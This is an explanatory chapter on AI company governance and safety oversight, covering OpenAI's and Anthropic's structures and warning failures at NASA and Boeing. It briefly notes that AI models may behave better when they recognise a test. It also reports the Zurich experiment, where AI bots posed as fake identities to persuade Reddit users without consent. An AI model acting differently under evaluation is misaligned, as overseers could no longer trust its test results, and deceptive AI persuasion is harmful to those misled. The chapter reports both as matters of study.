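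The directors were right in principle that a nonprofit created to make AI safe might sometimes do more good by closing a dangerous business than by running it. But Microsoft's offer removed that option, because the same people would have gone on building the same technology at a company where the nonprofit had no authority. Four days after the dismissal, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

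Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly triple its $29 billion valuation the year before. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing the shares at zero. The Thrive deal closed in February 2024.

This gave employees a strong financial reason to sign, but it does not show that they signed for the money. They may have admired Altman or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves, and refusing must have been hard when nearly everyone else had signed. Comparing employees who held many shares with those who held few would help separate these motives, but nobody has published such a comparison.

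### Whether the dismissal was about safety

McCauley and Toner gave their reasons for dismissing Altman in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that his long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures, and that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying". The directors needed to know about matters such as the disputes over the deployment safety board. Toner had earlier said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

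An outside review by WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired, reached a different conclusion in March 2024. It found that the former directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

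These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The directors do not seem to have been trying to stop a particular dangerous model, which supports the review. But a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it about safety, even if every current product is harmless. The review's criticism of the process is harder to answer. If the directors had collected evidence and prepared an explanation for employees, they might have kept enough support to survive the first weekend.

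In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming more commercial. Whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman was not at issue in Musk's claims.

### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so the company cannot remove it just by rewriting a policy.

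OpenAI's directors must also disregard investors' interests when they decide on safety and security, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter's 2026 summary of their research. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh those interests against the danger. On paper, then, OpenAI has one of the strongest safety bodies of any AI company.

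Its weakness is that the foundation and the company share directors and financial interests. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they approve budgets and hear about growth. The foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. It oversees the safety of products that pay for its charitable work, which is an institutional conflict of interest like that of a university with shares in a professor's start-up. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

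OpenAI has taken some steps to limit the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote, so he can hear what executives tell its directors. Both arrangements help with information, but neither reduces the foundation's financial interest in OpenAI's success.

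### Anthropic's structure since its listing

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting benefit. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each closed on November 20. Investors paid about $94 billion and got very little control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

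| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% in total at most | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

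The founders' single Class F share lets them win any general vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders, and it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company but have about five times the voting power that stake would normally give them.

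The trust's share has no expiry date. It lets the trustees elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee, it stated that the trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The other three trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well suited to judging an executive's honesty, but they would need help to judge a dispute about test results.

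Press accounts differ on how much the trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, reported that the trust could stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's main power is choosing directors. *Bilanz*'s description fits only the trust's right to reject a risk report that relies largely on the danger from other companies' systems. That right comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has rewritten before.

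Accounts of who can overrule the trust also differ, partly because the rules changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed the trust, described a failsafe that let a large supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter, who wrote before the listing, called this a "kill switch". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Public investors can't do so alone because they can't outvote the founders.

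Investors have only a limited right to sue over the trust. Sharma (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year before it can enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the listing price, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The company, the trustees and the founders' Class F company can also sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* had already warned that stockholders with this right might sue trustees who cost them money, but probably not trustees who allowed something dangerous but profitable.

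### A release that the safety body opposes

Suppose a company's tests suggest a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are adequate and wants to launch on Monday. The safety experts disagree and ask for another month.

At an ordinary company, the chief executive can overrule the experts unless the board steps in. The directors may not hear about the dispute in time to act, and the company has probably promised the launch to the stockholders who elect them.

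If OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends delaying a release, Altman or the person he has chosen to decide may still accept the risk. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release without dismissing anyone or persuading the company's directors, so it could act over a weekend if someone told it about the dispute in time. Investors cannot remove the committee's members. Altman could still appeal to the rest of the foundation's board, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

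At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the officer sides with the experts, Amodei should not be able to go ahead under the policy alone. If both want to launch, the trust cannot block them directly unless their case relies on other companies' risks. The trust elected four of the directors and can ask them to intervene. Those four have enough votes to order a delay or dismiss Amodei, but they owe their duties to the company and do not have to do what the trust asks. If they refused, the trust could replace them, but probably not by Monday.

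One empty board seat could change the outcome of a vote on delaying a launch. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, only three of the trust's four directors were in place in early October 2026, and the rules then let the chief executive break a tie. If those three had voted for a delay and the other three directors against it, Amodei could have decided whether to delay his own launch.

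If the trust forced a delay, the founders could try to overrule it, but they would need the employees' support. Employees would vote through a formal procedure, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023. The trust could also object publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, although an annual report would usually come too late to affect a launch.

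OpenAI's structure is therefore better suited to stopping one release quickly, while Anthropic's trust has more long-term influence over who runs the company. Neither structure prevents a safety body from hearing only the chief executive's version of a dispute.

A company also has to be able to afford a delay. Sharma recommends that, before the board approves any launch, the finance chief model the effects of a 90-day delay. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would use up about an eighth of that reserve, and postponing one model would cost much less because customers would keep using the older ones. A long halt would be harder to survive because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can pay for only if its revenue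 keeps growing.

### The argument that employees and suppliers cause drift

Amoral drift is the tendency of a company with a social purpose to move towards profit under pressure from those who stand to gain. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the idea in 2017 to explain what happens to companies with many small shareholders. A buyer offers these shareholders a high price because it plans to raise profits by dropping a costly protection. Many shareholders dislike the plan, but each knows that their own decision will hardly affect the result.

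For example, suppose a shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10 on each, or $10,000, by accepting the offer. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But if there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome, refusing is worth just $5 to her, so she sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this and may drop the protection themselves, which raises the share price and makes a takeover less attractive.

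Anthropic's Class F share prevents anyone from taking over the company by buying its public shares. OpenAI's nonprofit structure prevented this too, but its board lost anyway. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own large stakes in the company and also provide something it cannot do without. A worker with only a salary usually prefers a stable employer. Shares change that preference, because a risky project could make the worker rich if it succeeded, while a skilled AI researcher would lose little more than a few weeks to a job search if it failed.

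The 2023 crisis fits this argument well. Employees and Microsoft, who both had money at stake, did what no shareholder could have done. But the chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculation, and the employees may have had other motives for their letter, which is a good reason to be cautious.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, citing its competitors' behaviour, as the theory would predict. That same month it risked billions of dollars in revenue by refusing the Pentagon's demands. Many of the people who told Axios in November 2026 that unreleased models were too dangerous to launch worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, where employees commonly own shares. Owning shares does not stop everyone from asking for caution, but the prospect of losing money may affect how many are willing to ask.

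The pressure from suppliers is easier to document. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google's Class N shares have no votes, but it may not need votes to influence Anthropic if a delayed launch could cause the company to miss a target. The founders' own wealth matters too, because each held shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A 10% fall would cost each of them $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so about $400 million of that loss would be personal and charities would lose the rest.

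*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests, among other remedies, tying employees' pay to safety, so that they receive more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. OpenAI took a small step in this direction when it added responsibility for safety to performance reviews. But whoever measures safety would gain power over everyone's pay, and a company already drifting away from safety would rate itself generously. The chapter therefore suggests having an outside body do the measuring, similar to Anthropic's trust. Such share awards also usually pay out after about three years, which may be before a hidden danger appears.

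Another remedy is to pay employees and suppliers in cash and raise the money through special bonds. The company would not have to repay one kind if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce the value of existing shares. Both would make abandoning the mission expensive for the people who want to do it. But few investors are willing to accept low returns for a good cause, and AI companies need more money than those investors are likely to provide.

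### The argument that mission guardians do harm

A mission guardian is a person or body given power over a company to protect its purpose rather than its investors. Most critics worry that guardians will be too weak. Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, accept this concern but argue that guardians can also do too much, because they do not answer to investors and lose no money when they are wrong. Guardians may therefore harm both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

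The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered the sales inconsistent with that mission. The decision led to boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states, and in 2022 Unilever responded by overriding the directors and giving the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

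Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The ice-cream dispute can have caused only part of that loss, because Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after it tried to buy a large consumer health business. The dispute much more clearly damaged the directors' own cause.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, then gave up their seats, and several researchers known for caution later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". This is plausible but hard to establish, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the directors had done nothing. Sutskever and others might have left anyway, and the company has since adopted stricter rules for training.

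Both examples also support the opposite view, that stronger guardians might have achieved their aims. The guardians had the right to decide but could not enforce their decisions, because Unilever still controlled the business and OpenAI's employees could leave. With only two failures, it is difficult to tell whether the guardians' mistake was using their power at all or using it without enough support.

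Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic's kill switch. It would protect investors from reckless guardians, and it might help the mission if it made guardians prepare their case before acting. But a trustee who can be overruled has the most reason not to intervene when a launch is worth the most money, which may be when the public most needs a guardian. Since the listing, much depends on Anthropic's employees, whose support the founders would need. A delay could lower the value of their shares, but some of them know the danger better than any trustee.

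Oversight may be safer for everyone when the overseers can use a smaller power than dismissing the chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him, which threatened the whole company and united the staff against them. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk, because the foundation can still replace every director of the company. But the foundation's safety committee can now hold back one model for a month without dismissing Altman. Few employees would resign over a month's delay, and investors would lose far less than they nearly did in 2023.

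## How warnings lose force on the way up

A board or safety committee can stop a launch only if someone tells it about the danger. In a large organisation, a warning usually passes through several managers first, and each may shorten it, ask for better proof or decide that colleagues have already dealt with the danger. A sound warning can fail this way even when nobody lies or wants to take a reckless risk.

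The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is probably the best-documented case. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, and all seven crew members died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold forecast for the morning. By midnight Thiokol's managers had reversed that advice. A presidential commission led by William Rogers questioned the people involved, and their testimony fills much of its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

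### The seals before the last flight

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to expand into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder and expands more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

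Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Over the next few years the two organisations worked out how much erosion a ring could survive and accepted anything below that limit. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the second ring as a true backup, because the joint could bend and leave that ring unable to seal. Managers still cited the second ring as a reason to fly.

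In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and gas got past a primary O-ring and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber kept contact with moving metal. At 100°F it stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

In February 1985, Thiokol warned NASA in an 18-page briefing that low temperature had made a leak more likely. According to the Rogers Commission, by NASA's top-level review on February 21, managers had cut the briefing to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

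Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, placed a formal "launch constraint" on them in July 1985, after worse damage on a later flight. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it six times in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to relax.

The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last launch, but those safe returns were weak evidence that it was safe. A rocket with a 1-in-20 chance of failing on each flight still has a 29% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

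### The night of the teleconference

Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time on January 27 that the forecast for launch was about 26°F, 27 degrees below the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. They arranged a first call with NASA for 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay, and suggested alerting the head of the shuttle programme. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that Thiokol had questions that needed a closer look, and decided against it.

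The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

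The engineers' case had weaknesses. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. A flight in October 1985 had leaked at 75°F, which suggested that cold was not the main cause. An O-ring had also sealed in two tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

The engineers had better evidence in their own records, but nobody had assembled it. People on the call compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern, though one appears when the undamaged flights are included.

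| Seal temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after the accident. No one could tell from the table what would happen at 26°F, and all four cold flights had landed safely.

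At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's private discussion lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers.

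The managers had one new argument, which was that in tests a ring had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion on any ring in that type of joint. But Mulloy testified that the tests on damaged rings were done at ambient temperature, so they did not answer the question about cold. The managers also relied on the second ring, the backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on. The recommendation therefore changed under customer pressure, without new evidence about the risk the engineers had raised.

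Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had moved. In earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that its rockets were ready, but he testified that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove either that the seals would fail or that they would work, since Mulloy knew of no test of the complete seal below 40°F. With so little evidence, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

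When the call resumed, Kilminster recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Boisjoly believed managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz, but off the conference line, so the other engineers could not hear him.

### Who heard about the objection

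| Person | Role | Knowledge before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson | Thiokol engineers | All the data; opposed the launch |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | The whole argument and the reversal |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected, and the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Nothing about the objection |
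| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They discussed the ships waiting to recover the boosters from a stormy sea, but Mulloy did not mention the seals. He considered the question settled at his level because the launch would break no formal rule on seal temperature. Thomas testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

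Managers have to filter what they pass on. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same danger rating as the booster seals, and no executive could review the arguments about all of them before every flight. But even if each manager passes on four of every five serious doubts, only about half get through three handovers.

Better communication might not have prevented the Challenger accident. In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the damaged seals, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying, and let the flights continue. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work in 1986, blamed the accident more on years of poor technical decisions than on poor communication.

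### A deliberate gamble or a gradual mistake

One explanation is that managers knowingly took a risk to protect the schedule. NASA had promised cheap, routine spaceflight and was planning 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the Rogers Commission, it had struggled to fly nine in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

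The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from a similar view. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the launch had looked like a typical case of misconduct. After working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that it was a mistake. Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004) describes a sequence that repeated for years. Engineers found damage to the seals and treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it, decided the seals could tolerate it and recommended flying. The next safe flight made that decision a precedent, so the following team began from a lower standard. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

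If managers had been gambling in the years before the accident, we would expect them to have broken rules and hidden problems while their engineers protested. Vaughan found that Mulloy's waivers followed NASA's procedures, and that "acceptable risk" was standard wording for parts throughout the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves prepared the earlier assessments in favour of flying. Even McDonald had written to NASA in December 1985, while work on a repair continued, to ask it to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system.

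Some of the evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned Lund of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that "catastrophe" was a routine category in NASA's paperwork, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which does not sound routine. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, had told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. Following the rules is also a poor defence, because they let one manager waive the same warning six times.

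Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that schedule pressure affected what engineers and managers found reasonable before they consciously weighed any risk. A manager on the booster project told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. A failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while an eroded ring had cost very little.

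Her account better explains why NASA flew with damaged seals for four years. The commission's account better explains the night before the launch, when the engineers did object and their managers changed the answer within half an hour of hearing the customer's displeasure. The difference matters for prevention because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows that a launch is dangerous, but it will do little to stop one who believes that it is safe.

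The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam hit its wing, and investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in much the same way. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the investigators' report, so the finding is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving around within three limits: what the organisation can afford, how much work its staff can manage, and the point beyond which an accident can happen. Managers try to cut costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both tend to move the work closer to the safety limit.

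People notice when they approach the limits on cost and workload because they see bills and overtime every month. They may not notice the safety limit until they cross it, especially if the system has several layers of protection and removing one has no visible effect. A team that trims 5% from its testing before each of ten launches ends up doing about 60% of the original amount, although no single cut looked large.

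NASA's workload was heavy before the Challenger accident. Some contract employees at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious fuelling incident on January 6, 1986, less than five minutes before a planned lift-off and three weeks before Challenger's last flight. More frequent flights were also leaving astronauts less time to train in the simulator.

The model is hard to test, because after any accident an investigator can conclude that the organisation must have crossed the limit. It is more useful for choosing what to measure before an accident. Rasmussen recommended making the safety limit visible to the people doing the work, so they can see how much margin they are using.

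### Why people who see a danger stay silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The sample was small and the concerns were mostly about ordinary office matters, but the fear would presumably be stronger when a launch worth millions of dollars is at stake.

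Experiments show that a unanimous group can change what people are willing to say. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to pick which of three lines matched another in length. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. On those rounds, the 123 students went along with the group 37% of the time, while people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many errors.

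Asch's students had no careers at stake, and they could see the right answer for themselves, so the percentages do not transfer directly to engineers. But the effect of one ally suggests that it matters whether colleagues can hear a dissenter. McDonald's objections might have encouraged others if he had made them on the conference line when Reinartz asked for disagreement.

A manager can appoint someone to argue the other side, but this helps less than a genuine objection. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, cites experiments in which such "devil's advocates" had limited effects when the others knew the dissent was only a procedure.

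### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to replace them. But Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them, so an engineer acting for the FAA puts their own employer behind schedule by delaying an approval.

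The weakness of this arrangement became clear after the two 737 MAX crashes that led to the shareholder suit against Boeing's directors. In both crashes, a new automated system, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing did not pass the result on to the FAA and that the rules did not require it to. In 2016, some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate changes.

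Warnings could also fail at the regulator. House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had also treated past success as evidence of safety. Kroll and colleagues recount its argument that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

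Boeing surveyed its certifying employees in November 2016, a few months before the FAA approved the MAX. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers the results in its chapter on production pressure. Of the more than 500 employees who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The replies do not show how many gave in to the pressure, or whether it affected the parts of the aircraft that failed.

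The Transportation Department's inspector general later noted that the FAA had sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on these employees (Claims Journal, 2020). Such a letter opens an inquiry but does not establish that anyone broke a rule.

The problem seems to have outlasted the crashes. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 certifying employees, and about 35% described problems such as pressure or difficulty speaking openly with the regulator. If the 32 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 20% and 50%, which is too wide a range to tell whether conditions had improved since 2016. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the unit, but warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries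 and furlough rankings.

The House investigators blamed pressure, faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, and poor oversight by the FAA, and they rejected the idea of a single cause (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Staff of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

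### How far the comparison with AI holds

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers exaggerate how new their safety problems are. They see familiar conditions for disaster in the industry, including constant time pressure, rewards for releasing products and safety reviews that cannot block a release. They also criticise developers for treating a model's test scores as proof of safety, because accidents often come from the way people, software and incentives interact, even when every part works as intended. They chose their cases from past failures, so their evidence has the usual bias towards disasters.

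The comparison works best for how a warning moves through a company. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has doubts about a release, for example, much depends on how it summarises them for the decision-maker.

The comparison between Challenger and AI is much weaker for the evidence itself. Thiokol's engineers knew exactly how a seal could fail, and could measure how the rubber behaved at different temperatures. They also recovered the boosters after nearly every flight and could inspect the damage. AI developers have good tests for some dangers, such as the ability to break into computers, but no comparable way to measure how likely a model is to pursue a harmful goal. They also change the model between releases, so a safe year with one version is weaker evidence that the next will be safe. Some AI models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

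Kroll and colleagues reject talk of catastrophic risk from hypothetical future AI, and think it distracts from the organisations that build and use today's systems. Researchers who worry about such risks could accept most of the lessons about organisations and still reply that no machine in the history of engineering accidents has hidden its faults from inspectors.

Poor measurement makes the burden of proof more important. If safety staff have to prove that a new model is dangerous, they will usually fail, as Thiokol's engineers did. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe against every possible danger, it may never be able to release anything, including models that would do a great deal of good. Mulloy had a fair point when he complained about a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. A company can avoid that dispute by deciding before testing which results would delay a release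 and what it will do if the tests are inconclusive.

NASA could not call Challenger back after lift-off, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it if a warning turns out to be right. The company loses that option once it lets people download the model, and withdrawal comes too late if the model does serious harm before anyone notices.

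## Review bodies with the power to stop a project

On the night before the Challenger launch, the managers who judged the engineers' objection had an important customer waiting for their answer. A review body should give such decisions to people who have less to gain from going ahead. Five features largely determine whether such a body can withstand pressure.

Reviewers need a veto so that the people who want to proceed have to satisfy them and cannot ignore their advice. They also need early and direct access to the evidence, because someone who gets a summary the day before a launch cannot find what it leaves out or ask for another test. The project should not control their budget or careers. They should put their reasons in writing, which makes their decision harder to misreport later. Appeals should go to someone other than the person who wants to proceed.

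Few real bodies have all five. Those in the table keep written records, although outsiders often cannot read them.

| Body | Power to stop work | Evidence it sees | Who appoints it | Final say in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics committee | Veto | Plans, then reports of harm | The institution | The committee, if it refuses |
| US biosafety committee | Veto | Plans, then reports of accidents | The institution | The committee, and NIH for some experiments |
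| Trial monitoring board | Advice | Results as they come in | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor |
| Stanford's review of AI grants | Holds up the money | Plans | The university | The funding programme |
| NASA's technical authority | Veto over exceptions to technical rules | Engineering data | NASA, outside the project | NASA's administrator |

### Ethics committees

A US ethics committee has an unusually strong veto, which even the university's leaders cannot overrule. Federal rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. But the institution appoints the members and usually employs most of them, so they may have to refuse a study that their dean badly wants.

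The committees also miss a lot. They consider only a study's effects on the people taking part, according to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team that trains a dangerous AI model without human subjects may therefore never have to appear before one. Once a study begins, the committee relies mostly on the researchers to report problems.

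### Advice without a veto in Zurich

Some ethics committees can advise researchers but can't stop a project. In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich presented such a committee with a plan to test whether AI could change people's minds on Reddit, a discussion site. The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging". It recommended justifying the approach better, informing participants as much as possible and complying fully with the site's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

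The researchers did not follow this advice, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, their bots posted more than a thousand comments in a debating forum. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* described bots posing as a trauma counsellor, a sexual assault survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Nobody in the forum had agreed to take part. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers must inform participants of possible risks even when the risks are low.

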